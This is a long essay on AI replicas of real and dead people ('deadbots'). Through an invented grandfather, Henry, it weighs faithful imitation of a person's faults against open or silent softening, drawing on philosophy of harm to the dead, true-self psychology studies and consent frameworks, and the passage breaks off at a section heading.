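# Simulating a Real Person with AI: Faithful Imitation or Benevolence

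## What a replica of a real person is, and why its faults pose a problem

A replica is an AI system that speaks or decides as one particular real person. Most current replicas run on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Builders supply the model with a record of the person, which can include whatever text messages, letters, voice recordings, interviews and relatives' recollections are available. The person being imitated is called the represented person, and a replica of someone who has died is called a deadbot. The vocabulary is not settled, and *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) lists more than a dozen rival names, including griefbots, ghostbots, thanabots and mind clones.

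Builders and users generally want a good likeness, but real people are unkind, hold prejudices and give bad advice, and a good likeness will do the same. This creates a conflict between fidelity and benevolence. Fidelity is how closely a replica's answers match what the represented person would have said or chosen. Benevolence is answering in the way that best serves the user and others affected, whatever the person would have said. The two standards nearly coincide for a gentle and well-informed grandmother, but they conflict for a bully. Softening is making a replica kinder or safer than the person was. It is open if the user knows about it and silent otherwise.

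### Whom replicas represent

Much of the writing on replicas is about those of dead relatives and partners, known as deadbots. Their users are unusual judges of a replica's accuracy because they knew the person and can compare each answer with their own memories.

Replicas can be made of living people too. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) call such a replica a generative clone, and imagine a busy professional whose clone answers her less important email in her own style. A living person can object to a replica or correct it, but only if someone consults them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who built a replica of an ex-boyfriend because she wanted to communicate with him and could not.

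With historical figures the position is almost reversed. The Musée d'Orsay in Paris hired a start-up to make a chatbot of Vincent van Gogh from his writings. Its users never knew him, but they can check what it says against his letters. Public figures who died recently still have families. In January 2024 a fan used AI to produce an unauthorised special in the voice of the comedian George Carlin, which distressed Carlin's daughter.

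Finally, some people make replicas of themselves. DeepBrain AI films and interviews its customers in a seven-hour session, and HereAfter AI interviews its customers through an app. These customers choose what material their replica is based on, and can leave out anything unflattering.

### How a language model comes to speak as someone

Developers train a language model in stages. In general training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well which word comes next. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected testers in 2020, learned from half a trillion words, according to Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated reprint of a newspaper story by Jason Fagone. At this stage, a model can continue a love letter as easily as a racist pamphlet. In assistant training, developers then train the model further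 on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it becomes helpful, polite and unwilling to cause harm.

Builders usually introduce the represented person only after that, in one or more of three ways. A persona prompt is text given to the model before a conversation that describes whom it should speak as. With retrieval, software finds relevant passages of the record and gives them to the model before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's record, which changes the model's weights. As Kozlovski and colleagues explain, builders often add guardrails, such as filters that block certain topics or words.

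Because the replica is built on a general model, it can answer questions that the person's record doesn't cover. The model also picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Simpler systems have neither property. StoryFile, a company that films people answering questions, plays the clip that best fits a visitor's question. Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil created from the papers of his late father Fred, replies only in exact quotations. The only insults such a system can produce are those already in the record.

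### From memorial chatbots to Doubao

In November 2015, a car in Moscow killed Roman Mazurenko, a young entrepreneur. Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead* that his friend Eugenia Kuyda, a software developer, collected several thousand messages from people who had known him, left out what was too personal, and made a bot that answered as Roman. One person who tried it was struck that "the phrases he speaks are really his", according to Casey Newton's report on the bot, excerpted in Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016). Mazurenko's mother found she was learning what her son had thought about subjects they had never discussed.

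After doctors diagnosed his father John with lung cancer in April 2016, the American journalist James Vlahos recorded twelve 90-minute conversations with him, 91,970 words in all, and arranged them in a program for writing dialogue with fictional characters. Longreads' *A Son's Ambitious Plans to Give His Father Everlasting Artificial Life* (2017) reproduces the first session Vlahos's mother had with the resulting "Dadbot". It gave her one of John's stock grammar lectures, on the verb "to be" and the predicate nominative. She recognised his pedantry, a small fault, and laughed because she had heard the lecture "a million times".

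Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, needed far less material. In September 2020 he paid five dollars for an account on Project December, a website that ran on GPT-3, and made a replica of his fiancée Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier at 23. He entered a few of her old messages and an early persona prompt, a paragraph that took him an hour to write. It called her a "free-spirited, ambidextrous Libra" and introduced a conversation between grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost. He talked with the replica all night. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that OpenAI later cut off the site's access to GPT-3 for a time, citing bots that mimic real people without explicit consent.

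People then began using replicas in business and public life. In 2025, an Arizona court watched an avatar of Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage shooting, tell the defendant that he believed in forgiveness. Kozlovski and colleagues note that Pelkey's sister reportedly wrote the script. By July 2026, start-ups were making simulations of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to the CBS News report *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*.

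Others used a general chatbot. Doubao, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had 382 million monthly users by June 2026 and let anyone create a custom character. *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), follows Luo Mengmeng, who typed in her grandfather's character and habits and paid someone to clone his voice from old recordings. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules against services that encourage emotional dependence took effect, and Doubao and its rival Qwen withdrew the feature the same day. When Luo typed "Grandpa" after midnight, she got a red exclamation mark. Doubao's users had three months to move their characters to a sister app before they were deleted.

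### Henry

Henry, an invented example, was a grandfather who left behind a box of letters and 30,000 messages, and his family would like to talk to him again. He was affectionate and wrote to every grandchild, but he was also short-tempered, and cutting to anyone who contradicted him. He despised one immigrant group, and he told relatives to stop taking the pills their doctors had prescribed.

Before they consider his faults, they have several decisions to make, which Morris and Brubaker sort into seven kinds. Provenance is whether Henry made or authorised the replica himself, or others did so with or without his agreement. The deployment timeline is whether the replica is first used before or after his death; starting before would let Henry adjust it. Multiplicity is whether there is one replica or several, perhaps a franker one for his widow and another for the grandchildren. The cutoff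 date determines whether the replica stays as Henry was or goes on changing, for instance by learning of a wedding or an election. Embodiment ranges from plain text to an avatar or a robot. The type of representee matters little here; Morris and Brubaker include it because people may want replicas of their pets.

The remaining choice, whether a replica presents itself as a reincarnation of the dead person or as a representation of him, bears most directly on his faults. The two differ in cues such as pronouns, tense, the replica's name and whether it may claim to be alive. In practice, much of the difference is between speaking in the first person ("I miss you") and in the third ("he would have missed you"). "Stop taking those pills" and "Henry used to tell people to stop taking their pills" carry the same information about Henry, but only the first is an instruction. Morris and Brubaker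 do not think either option is right everywhere. They suspect that speaking as the dead person is less risky for a replica of Abraham Lincoln than for one of a family member.

Henry's temper is a fault of character. Because it shows in his manner more than in his opinions, it runs through thousands of messages, and nobody can remove it by deleting a few. It hurts whoever is talking to him, but it may also be part of what the family misses. *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解* (黄, 2026) tells the story of Xue Hanlin, an AI student at Peking University who made a replica of his father. When Xue typed "I miss you", the replica told him in north-eastern dialect to stop making a scene. A warmer reply would have been less like his father, who in Xue's memory had never talked that way. Morris and Brubaker also imagine a harder case than gruffness, in which an abusive spouse designs a replica to go on abusing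 the survivors.

His contempt for immigrants is a prejudice, a standing judgement about a group. The replica might not express it for months, until somebody mentions a new neighbour. The prejudice harms people outside the conversation, or a grandson's wife who is taking part. It can also harm the family. Morris and Brubaker give "your grandfather was racist" as an example of how a replica can harm the living by association.

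The advice about the pills is harmful because it combines a false belief about the world with a push to act on it. Henry meant it kindly, so making his replica gentler would not remove the danger and might make the advice more persuasive. The harm depends on whether the user obeys. Spitale and Germani worry about people who make life decisions "because my AI mom said so", and Morris and Brubaker worry about mourners who treat a replica as an oracle.

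One sentence can contain all of these faults. Henry might snap at his niece that only a fool would swallow what a foreign doctor gives her. If the builder filters out the slur, the cruelty and the medical advice remain.

### Person, record, replica and the user's good

If the finished replica says something vile or suspiciously sweet, anyone who wants to correct it first needs to know where the answer came from. Henry's record differs from Henry, and the replica differs from the record, so either gap could be the source. The answer could also be perfectly faithful to Henry and still be bad for the person who hears it. More material may narrow the first gap and better methods the second, but neither will make a faithful answer safe for that person.

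A record contains only what someone happened to write down or say near a microphone, and only to particular people. Xue had about 3,000 messages between himself and his father. The model found one phrase of approval in them, roughly "well done, you'll go far". Xue remembers hardly any other praise from him, so the record was accurate on that point. But no message could convey the nights when the two of them sat smoking in a dark living room without speaking. Henry's messages will make him look more tolerant than he was if he kept his remarks about immigrants for the dinner table, and less tolerant if he poured them out to one brother who saved everything. Survivors also edit the record. Lin Yue, another of the mourners whom 澎湃新闻 interviewed, rewrote her dead boyfriend's profile five or six times and removed his cancer so that he could be healthy there.

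A model given little information about a person has to invent the rest. Li Hui, in the same report, told the model only that the character was her father, that he had died in a car accident in 2015, and that he called her by her childhood name. In their last telephone call she had refused to meet him. When she apologised to the replica for this, it told her not to be sorry, since Dad knew that she carried him in her heart. The reply comforted her greatly, but her father might not have said it. She had told the model nothing about his character, so it based the forgiveness on what loving fathers generally say. Barbeau's replica of Jessica produced less comforting inventions. It called Jessica's sister "our daughter" and, when he asked about Jessica's childhood nicknames, offered "General Skankapop". He also knew that a new copy made from the same text might be angry, and Nieman Storyboard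 reports that he doubted he could cope with a Jessica who said hurtful things.

A larger record only partly solves the problem. Kozlovski and colleagues observe that retrieval can show that a passage supports an answer, but users still cannot know that the person would have given it. They add that people often face choices in which several options fit their values equally well, and they settle the matter by choosing. In such cases, there is no single right answer for a replica to reproduce. If it picks one of the options, the choice is the system's own, and at best it is something the person might have done.

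Henry's advice about the pills is the clearest example of fidelity conflicting with the user's good. A replica of him built from a complete record could repeat it word for word and put a relative in hospital. Milder conflicts are probably more common. Xue later got his father's phone and added its contents to the replica. The new version mentioned his father's friends and was closer to the man's real character, but Xue said that this was not the father he knew. He has not talked to it since, though he keeps it in case he needs it. Morris and Brubaker foresee something similar for mourners in general, who tend to remember the dead through "rose-colored glasses" and may find that a replica keeps reminding them of the bad traits.

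A more pleasant replica is not necessarily a more benevolent one. Chen used Doubao to build a replica of her ex-boyfriend that was more attentive than he had been and always available. She exchanged over 35,000 messages with it and came to value it above her actual memories. She told Sixth Tone that the habit had become an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. She might have let go sooner if the replica had been as inattentive as the real man.

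## Choosing the standard: arguments for fidelity and for softening

Henry's family could ask a builder to reproduce him as he was or to make him milder, either openly or without saying so. Much of the philosophical writing on replicas is about whether anyone should make them at all, but many of its arguments also apply to this choice. An ancient dispute over whether the dead can be harmed is also relevant, as are recent experiments in which psychologists asked people which changes would turn a man into somebody else.

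### Whether silent softening deceives

Suppose the builder filters out Henry's contempt for immigrants and tells nobody. A granddaughter who never heard him talk about immigrants asks the replica what he would think of her new immigrant neighbours and gets a kind reply. The builder has given her a false belief about her grandfather.

One argument against filtering a replica's answers is that it deceives the user. By giving the replica a real man's name and drawing on his letters, the builder invites users to treat its answers as evidence of what he would have said. Users do treat them this way, as Roman Mazurenko's mother did when she learned her son's opinions from his bot. But the builder knows that the answers on filtered subjects are not evidence of the man's views, and knowingly giving someone a false belief without her agreement is deception.

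People who know they are talking to a chatbot can still be misled about the dead person it imitates. *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (Buben, 2025) attributes to the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler roughly the view that mourners know the person isn't there and are engaging in make-believe, as people do when they talk to an absent friend. But someone can pretend that Henry is present and still sincerely believe what she learns about him, just as readers of a historical novel know that the author invented the dialogue and still come away with beliefs about Napoleon. Spitale and Germani treat disclosure as a matter of whether the system is clearly identified as artificial. A replica of Henry could meet that standard in every message while misleading the family about his opinions.

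Deliberate softening deserves more blame than the unintended errors found in every replica. A builder who has removed the person's bigotry knows exactly where the replica is unreliable but doesn't tell users, while a builder who doesn't know where the errors are can only give a general warning. The motive may also be worse than tact. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, recounts an example from Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi in which a company makes an introverted dead person more outgoing so that customers talk to the replica for longer. Öhman and Floridi count this as a wrong to the dead, but the company has also fooled the customer.

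This argument is an objection only to undisclosed softening. If the builder tells the granddaughter that the replica will not voice Henry's views on immigrants, she misses something but forms no false belief. Henry's widow could even ask the builder to cut the insults without telling her where. She would have consented to not knowing, but her consent would not cover a grandchild who opens the replica ten years later. By the same reasoning, a builder may not secretly make Henry ruder than he was to make the replica more entertaining.

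### Whether misrepresentation can harm the dead

Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, also sees the dead person as a victim. *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) warns that survivors who want a sanitised reminder, or the moderation that AI companies apply to their models, could water down a dead person's views, and that "the dead have no redress". This assumes that the dead have something to lose, which the Greek philosopher Epicurus denied. He argued that death comes only once we no longer exist, and that good and bad lie in sensation, which the dead lack. On this view, a false replica may wrong Henry's family but cannot wrong Henry, because he no longer exists.

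The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people can be harmed without feeling it. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he defined harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as a stake in how things turn out. On this view, people whose friends slander them behind their backs are harmed whether or not they hear of it. Feinberg imagined a woman who spends decades building an institution. In one version it collapses just before she dies and her friends hide the news, and in another it collapses just after her death. She never learns of the collapse in either version, and Feinberg thought it arbitrary to say that only one of them harms her.

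The Epicurean can still object that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. George Pitcher's article *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) gave the answer that Feinberg adopted, which is that the victim is the living person as he was before death, whose interests the later event defeats. The later event doesn't have to cause anything in the past. In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Similarly, a false replica of Henry made this year would make it true, while he was alive, that his wish to be remembered accurately would fail.

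An Epicurean can reply that being the president before last does Reagan no harm, and that a harm ought to make someone's life go worse while he is living it. Philosophers have not settled this, but many people behave as if they owed the dead something. Buben points to the common distaste for a widower who starts dating too soon. Even an Epicurean could object to a general licence to falsify the dead, because living people care how others will portray them after they die and would have reason to worry.

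Even if Henry has such interests, that alone does not favour fidelity. He may have cared most about his good name, which a softened replica would protect. But an interest in a good reputation is weaker when the reputation is false. Defamation law generally treats the living this way, since truth is a defence however much it hurts. Flattering changes can also betray what someone stood for. Most atheists would object to a replica of themselves that comforted their family with talk of heaven, even if the family found it more pleasant. So posthumous interests, if they exist, count against false portraits, whether flattering or unflattering, but they do not require a replica to repeat everything its subject ever said.

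### The people he hurt, and the people who want to hear him

Henry's niece endured his temper for twenty years. If the family's replica is sweet to everyone, her cousins' children will grow up knowing a gentle Henry, and her account of him will sound like a grudge. Her stake in an honest record does not depend on any theory about the dead. The letters still exist, and a replica is not an archive, but the family may consult the replica every week and never read the letters. Over time, the replica would then shape what they believe about him.

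She has a stake in people knowing how he behaved, but that gives her no reason to want a replica to behave the same way. Spitale and Germani mention the risk that a survivor of domestic abuse will run into a replica of the abuser. A replica that tells a great-nephew "Henry was often cruel to your aunt" serves her better than one that acts out the cruelty.

Some relatives will want the demonstration. Nobody proposes to stop competent adults from reading Henry's cruellest letters, so it seems that they may also hear him as he was, if they know what they are asking for. Lindemann would restrict access because a deadbot, unlike a letter, answers new questions. She fears that it may keep mourners from accepting a death and make them depend on it to manage their feelings. She suggests that governments classify deadbots as medical devices. Makers would then have to prove them harmless and useful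 before release, and use would be limited to supervised patients diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief disables someone for many months or years.

The objection to this is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with adults' choices for their own good. Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is not really the person's own. In John Stuart Mill's example of the soft kind, a bystander may grab a man about to step onto a bridge he does not know is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Warnings about what a replica of Henry will say are easy to defend as soft paternalism, but a ban on use by anyone without a diagnosis is not. Lindemann acknowledged in 2022 that there was no empirical evidence on how deadbots affect grief.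 Spitale and Germani cite a finding that nearly 96 per cent of people keep up a bond with the dead, through dreams or talking at a graveside, without government supervision.

Lindemann would say she is protecting autonomy, because a user who feels unable to stop is easy to exploit. The company can raise the fee, or have a dead grandmother's replica recommend a T-shirt. This is a good reason to control what companies do and to make it easy to leave, but a weaker reason to keep ordinary mourners out. It is also a reason to avoid sudden restrictions, because Lindemann expects that losing a deadbot would return some users to an earlier stage of grief, and regulators can cause that loss as easily as bankruptcy can. Luo Mengmeng lost her grandfather's replica when the Chinese rules took effect.

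Under her proposal, regulators could also forbid companies to alter a portrayal to make it more addictive, as with the introvert turned extrovert. But the proposal would probably require some softening too, since a device that had to be proven harmless could not tell patients to stop taking their pills, even if the real person would have.

### Who is speaking when a replica insults someone

The case for softening begins with the operator, the living person who chose the replica's material, runs the software and could have stopped the sentence. Insulting, advising and promising are acts that people perform by speaking, and a dead man can't perform them. Henry insulted his niece when he called her a fool, but if a replica calls her one after his death, the new insult must be the act of someone alive or of nobody. "Henry would have said it" explains where the words came from, but it no more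 excuses the operator than it would excuse a cousin who insulted her while imitating Henry at his funeral.

A replica's insults differ from the vile lines an actor speaks, for which nobody blames the actor. An actor playing a bigot abuses other characters with lines the playwright wrote in advance, whereas the replica composes a new remark about the real niece and sends it to her. Restricting a replica to exact quotation, as Fredbot does, would reduce the operator's part in choosing the words. The operator would still bear some responsibility, since an old insult aimed at a new target also hurts.

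This argument also applies to kind words. If operators are responsible for the insult, they are also responsible for "I was always proud of you" when Henry never said or thought it. Operators can therefore use the argument to justify withholding cruel remarks, but not to justify inventing praise.

Harm is a more familiar reason to soften. A user who asks for the unedited Henry accepts the risk to herself, but she cannot accept it for the husband sitting beside her, whose family Henry despised. Her choice also does little to protect a relative who believes the advice about the pills. A defender of fidelity can reply that the living Henry posed the same risks and nobody silenced him. But his relatives could argue with him or avoid him until he cooled down, and he may sometimes have been sorry the next morning, whereas the replica is available at any hour and cannot feel sorry.

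Softening may also be what Henry would have wanted. Many people are ashamed of the worst things they have said and would hate to have them repeated to their grandchildren. If Henry was one of them, leaving those remarks out respects his considered wishes, even though it departs from his habits. But he cannot confirm this, and his relatives are likely to attribute their own wishes to him. The record gives some protection against this. If his letters contain apologies, a replica that snaps and never apologises is inaccurate by anyone's standard. If he defended his views on immigrants to the end, the family should not invent a private repentance. It would be better still to have asked him, which belongs with the question of consent.

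The last argument for softening comes from custom. Tradition credits Chilon of Sparta, in the sixth century BC, with the maxim that one should speak no ill of the dead. Index on Censorship asks what happens "if the dead speak ill of you", a possibility the maxim never had to cover. Mourners leave out a man's drinking and debts, but they do not claim that he never drank. The customs that Spitale and Germani describe protect the memory of the dead from distortion as well as from disrespect. Custom allows a family to keep quiet about Henry's prejudice, at least in front of strangers, but does not support having his replica praise immigration.

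### What people count as the real person

Henry's family will judge the likeness by whether it feels like him, and that judgement is itself biased. Two relevant lines of research support different conclusions.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car crash. Each person read one of five versions, in which Jim either woke up unchanged or had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version to pass the midpoint.

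Two of the later studies used a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. In one, 209 people judged how much a pill that removed a single trait would change someone. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and judged how much each of 56 changes had altered the friend's true self.

| Kind of trait | Pill removes it | Old friend has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
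| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The individual items are more relevant to softening Henry. A pill that stopped a person being a jerk scored 64.0, about the same as one that removed empathy (64.3) and well above one that erased cherished memories of time with parents (53.4). Among the changes in the old friend, becoming racist (74.1) or cruel (70.6) scored highest, but becoming forgiving (61.9) or generous (61.0) also scored higher than the fading of his childhood memories (48.5). In a further study, 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and being funny in 23 per cent. A builder who captures Henry's jokes and anecdotes but gives him a new moral character may therefore produce somebody the family does not recognise.

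These were strangers in stories, and a replica is not a person who has changed. Better evidence comes from families. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, describes research on relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities. These relatives saw more change "deep down" than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral changes, whether positive or negative, disrupt perceived identity more than memory loss does. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2025 replication of the basic finding.

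The other line of research concerns the direction of the change. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people see someone's true self more in behaviour they think good than in behaviour they think bad. In the first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed, for instance from a deadbeat father into a loving one or the reverse, and said whether the new behaviour came from his true self, the deepest part of his being, or from his surface self, the things he had learned from society or others. They tended to attribute improvements to the true self and declines to the surface self. The second study, with 201 people, found that the answers depended on the participants' own politics. In one example from this research, liberals assign a man's homosexual urges to his true self and conservatives do not.

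In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Their effect sizes are roughly the share of the variation in answers that each effect explains. The preference for good changes shrank from 0.39 to 0.20, which is still large, when people had to choose between the two selves. The political effect grew from 0.04 to 0.35. Chambers (2025), who oversaw the peer review, notes in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that the political effect appeared in both liberals and conservatives.

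This helps to explain how a softened replica could seem more faithful to a family. Suppose Henry's daughter reads two replies about the new neighbours, one contemptuous and close to his own words, the other gruff but welcoming. She compares them with her idea of who he was deep down. If she is like most people in these studies, she believes he was good deep down and that his prejudice came from his upbringing and his generation. Saying "He was a product of his time" assigns the prejudice to his surface self. So the invented reply seems more like her father than the authentic one, which reads like him on a bad day. Her brother, who shares Henry's views, may choose the other way. Both would describe their choice as a judgement about accuracy, but it would partly reflect what they themselves approve of.

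According to Strohminger and colleagues, the tendency appears in misanthropes and in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States. People apply it to themselves too, so Henry probably thought that he was good underneath. When they wrote, the only manipulation that had removed the tendency was telling participants outright that a person's true self was bad.

The two findings are more compatible than they first seem. Moral character matters a great deal to recognition, but Strohminger and colleagues report that improvement disrupts recognition less than deterioration does. A softened Henry should therefore lose some likeness, but less than a Henry made crueller than he was. None of these experiments used a replica, so the size of the effect in conversation with one is unknown. Still, they give a builder reason to doubt a relative who says "that's him", because the relative might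 say the same of a softened Henry.

### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, whose work Buben discusses, have proposed a test for copies of real people that they hope most ethical views could accept. Making and using a copy is permissible if the person gave informed consent, the copy does at least some good, people who deal with it know it is a copy, someone has taken suitable steps against harm, and the occasion does not call for the real person. They offer these conditions as jointly sufficient, so a copy that fails one may still be permissible but would need a separate argument.

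Henry's replica does not meet the first condition, consent, because nobody asked him. For people who died without consenting, Danaher and Nyholm favour a waiting period, perhaps modelled on copyright, which lasts about seventy years after death. The requirement that a replica do some good is so mild that a little comfort for one grandchild would meet it.

Their transparency condition requires only that users know they are talking to a copy, so a secretly softened Henry with a clear AI label satisfies it. To prevent the granddaughter from being deceived, the condition would also have to require disclosure of deliberate changes to his character.

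The condition about harm can support either fidelity or softening. Danaher and Nyholm's list of possible harms includes manipulation and the erosion of trust, but also poor likenesses that mislead people about what someone was like. Filtering Henry's slurs reduces the risk to the grandson's wife but increases the risk of a misleading likeness. Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge that they have no method for weighing these harms against each other. By default, they hold that the party with the most control over the copy's effects should reduce the risk, which again suggests that the operator is responsible.

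The last condition is the most useful one for Henry's family. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a busy man who sends a copy of himself to chat with his wife in the evenings, when she wants him to be the one listening. Apologies and forgiveness also seem to need to come from the actual person. The softening the niece might most like to hear is "I'm sorry for how I treated you", but only Henry could have given her that apology. The forgiveness that Li Hui received from her father's replica raises the same doubt.

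### Buben on replacing the dead

Buben's worry would remain even if Henry had consented and everyone knew about every edit. He distinguishes recollection, which keeps mourners aware of what they have lost, from replacement, which fills the dead person's role with something else. He thinks interactive replicas make replacement easier than photographs or letters do. The philosopher Patrick Stokes adds a reason drawn from Kant, that we wrong the dead when we treat them only as means to our own ends. Stokes compares a memorial page to a stuffed pet, and a replica to a new pet of the same breed with the old one's name. If the new pet satisfies us, perhaps we loved having a pet rather than that particular animal.

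Lindemann finds the worry unconvincing, because she cannot imagine a chatbot making her forget that her mother had died. Buben answers that people can use a replica as a stand-in while knowing perfectly well what it is. Krueger and Osler defend replicas by arguing that users know a replica has no life of its own to share, and so are unlikely to mistake it for the relationship they lost. Buben replies that better technology may hide the difference. Krueger and Osler also praise the way a replica of a dead partner might help someone see a colleague's unkind remark in a better light, but Buben regards that as replacement already under way. He concedes that the needs of the newly bereaved may outweigh his objection for a while.

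Softening for comfort fits Buben's description closely. A family that removes Henry's temper because it gets in the way of grandfatherly warmth at bedtime has kept his role but changed his character. Yet perfect imitation would not satisfy Buben either, because a replica that got the temper exactly right might replace Henry more completely than a sweet one. Stokes tentatively suggests building glitches into replicas to remind users what they are dealing with. An openly softened replica has a similar effect, because the user is reminded that Henry is not there each time it breaks off to explain that it will not repeat what he thought of the neighbours.

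### The room between silent softening and unrestricted imitation

Softening a simulation without telling the user is deceptive, which is enough to rule it out unless the user has agreed to it in advance. This argument holds whether or not the dead have interests, though anyone who thinks they do has a further objection, and so does the niece. The arguments for softening do not justify hiding it. Custom only excuses leaving things out. Henry's supposed wishes are mostly guesswork, and the true-self studies suggest that people will guess in ways that flatter themselves.

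Unrestricted imitation fails because the operator is responsible for what the replica does to people who never agreed to hear it. An adult user's consent removes much of the objection to rudeness aimed at that user, but little of the objection to harming the grandson's wife or the patient with the pills. This conclusion also does not depend on the contested premises, since it would hold even if Epicurus were right and every mourner were perfectly resilient.

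A grandson who knew Henry, understands what he is asking for and wants the temper left in can still reasonably have it. When the replica leaves something out, it should say so and not substitute the opposite. It can truthfully say "Henry had harsh opinions about that, and this replica doesn't repeat them," but "Henry would have welcomed them" would be false. Speaking about Henry in the third person often makes this easier. The omissions will make the replica less like Henry, and Strohminger and Nichols's results suggest that his family will feel the loss.

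How much to hold back depends on who is listening and why. Henry's twelve-year-old granddaughter does not need to hear the slurs verbatim, but a historian of his town might.

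## Getting consent and deciding what it covers

Henry's relatives have to guess what he would have allowed, because nobody asked him. Even if he had agreed to a chatbot of himself, they would still have to guess who may switch it off, whether it may shout at his niece, and whether it may use his brother's letters. His niece and brother might also expect to be asked.

### Whose consent is at stake

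*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes between the data donors, data recipients and service interactants of a deadbot. The donor is the person whose data goes into the replica, whether or not they agreed to it. The recipient has the data after the donor dies, often because they corresponded with the donor. The interactant is the intended user. A granddaughter who uploads Henry's letters so that she can talk to his deadbot is both recipient and interactant, while a cousin she sends the link to is only an interactant.

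Most writing on consent concerns the donor. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invent a service called Stay to show why the user's consent matters too. A dying man secretly uses it to make a replica of himself and names his two adult children as its users. After the funeral, his son ignores the link to the replica and receives many reminders, some written by the replica. His daughter finds the replica comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to deactivate it, the company refuses because her father had prepaid for twenty years.

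Under Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's principle of mutual consent, the company would need the children's explicit agreement before introducing them to the replica, and would have to let them leave whenever they liked. The researchers would also keep deadbots off social media, except those of historical public figures, and allow no notifications outside the service. Consent matters even more for a faithful replica of a difficult man, because someone who agrees to try a memorial chatbot has not agreed to be insulted by it. A builder who keeps Henry's temper therefore has to mention it in the invitation.

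The three roles leave out many of the people in the record. Suppose Henry's niece once wrote to him about a miscarriage, and his brother about a debt. A replica that can draw on those messages might mention either to a cousin. Henry could have given permission to use his own words, but he could not have waived his niece's privacy. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes giving people in her position "affected-party standing". The provider would have to accept her objection for review, preserve the disputed material, identify who authorised the replica and explain its decision, but she would not have an automatic veto. That is reasonable for a shared photograph, since a veto would let one hostile relative block the whole project, but it is too weak for a secret, because a review cannot undo the disclosure once the cousin has heard it. A family should therefore ask people before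 including anything they shared in confidence.

### Being simulated, being shown with faults and being improved

Suppose Henry had agreed to be simulated. He might have pictured a machine that tells his fishing stories, without thinking about how it would portray his character. Agreeing to appear with his faults would go further, because grandchildren who never saw him angry could then judge him for it. Agreeing to be improved would let the builder make him milder than he was. Some people might accept a replica only if it flattered them, and others only if it left their words unchanged.

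Each permission has limits. Henry may let the replica show his temper, but he cannot agree on his niece's behalf to let it insult her. He may give up his claim to be portrayed accurately, but the builder would still have to tell users about the changes.

None of these permissions covers changes that serve the company. In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenarios, a woman makes a free replica of her grandmother that reproduces her accent and typing errors. While the woman is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the replica recommends a delivery service. Her grandmother would never have suggested that, and the recommendation doesn't benefit the woman.

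Consent also has to be informed. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on replicas in Holocaust testimony, discusses what a person needs to know beforehand, whether consent can be withdrawn, and whether anyone can truly consent to being replicated, since nobody can truly consent to slavery. The comparison with slavery seems too strong for a chatbot that relatives can switch off. But donors lose all control over the chatbot when they die, which is a good reason to set limits in advance.

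Showing Henry sample replies would help him more than describing the technology. The builder could prepare twenty, on subjects such as the neighbours and the pills, each in a faithful and a milder version, and ask which he would let his grandchildren read. If he protests that he would never say such a thing, the builder can show him the message in which he said it, and he may change his mind about what he wants kept.

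People also change their minds after consenting. For research that clones living people from their online posts, *Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) recommends dynamic consent, which people can revise as the use of their data changes. The dead can't revise their consent, so the nearest substitute is an end date for the replica and a named person who can stop it earlier.

Michael Bommer came close to this arrangement. After he was diagnosed with terminal cancer, he worked with the company Eternos on a replica of himself, recording 300 phrases for its voice and answering questions about his life. According to a German report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, his wife would own the replica and could decide whether to delete it. She was unsure whether she would ever use it. Bommer's consent was unusually clear, but the replica depended on other companies' language models, which could change after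 his death.

### How much the dead person's wishes matter to the public

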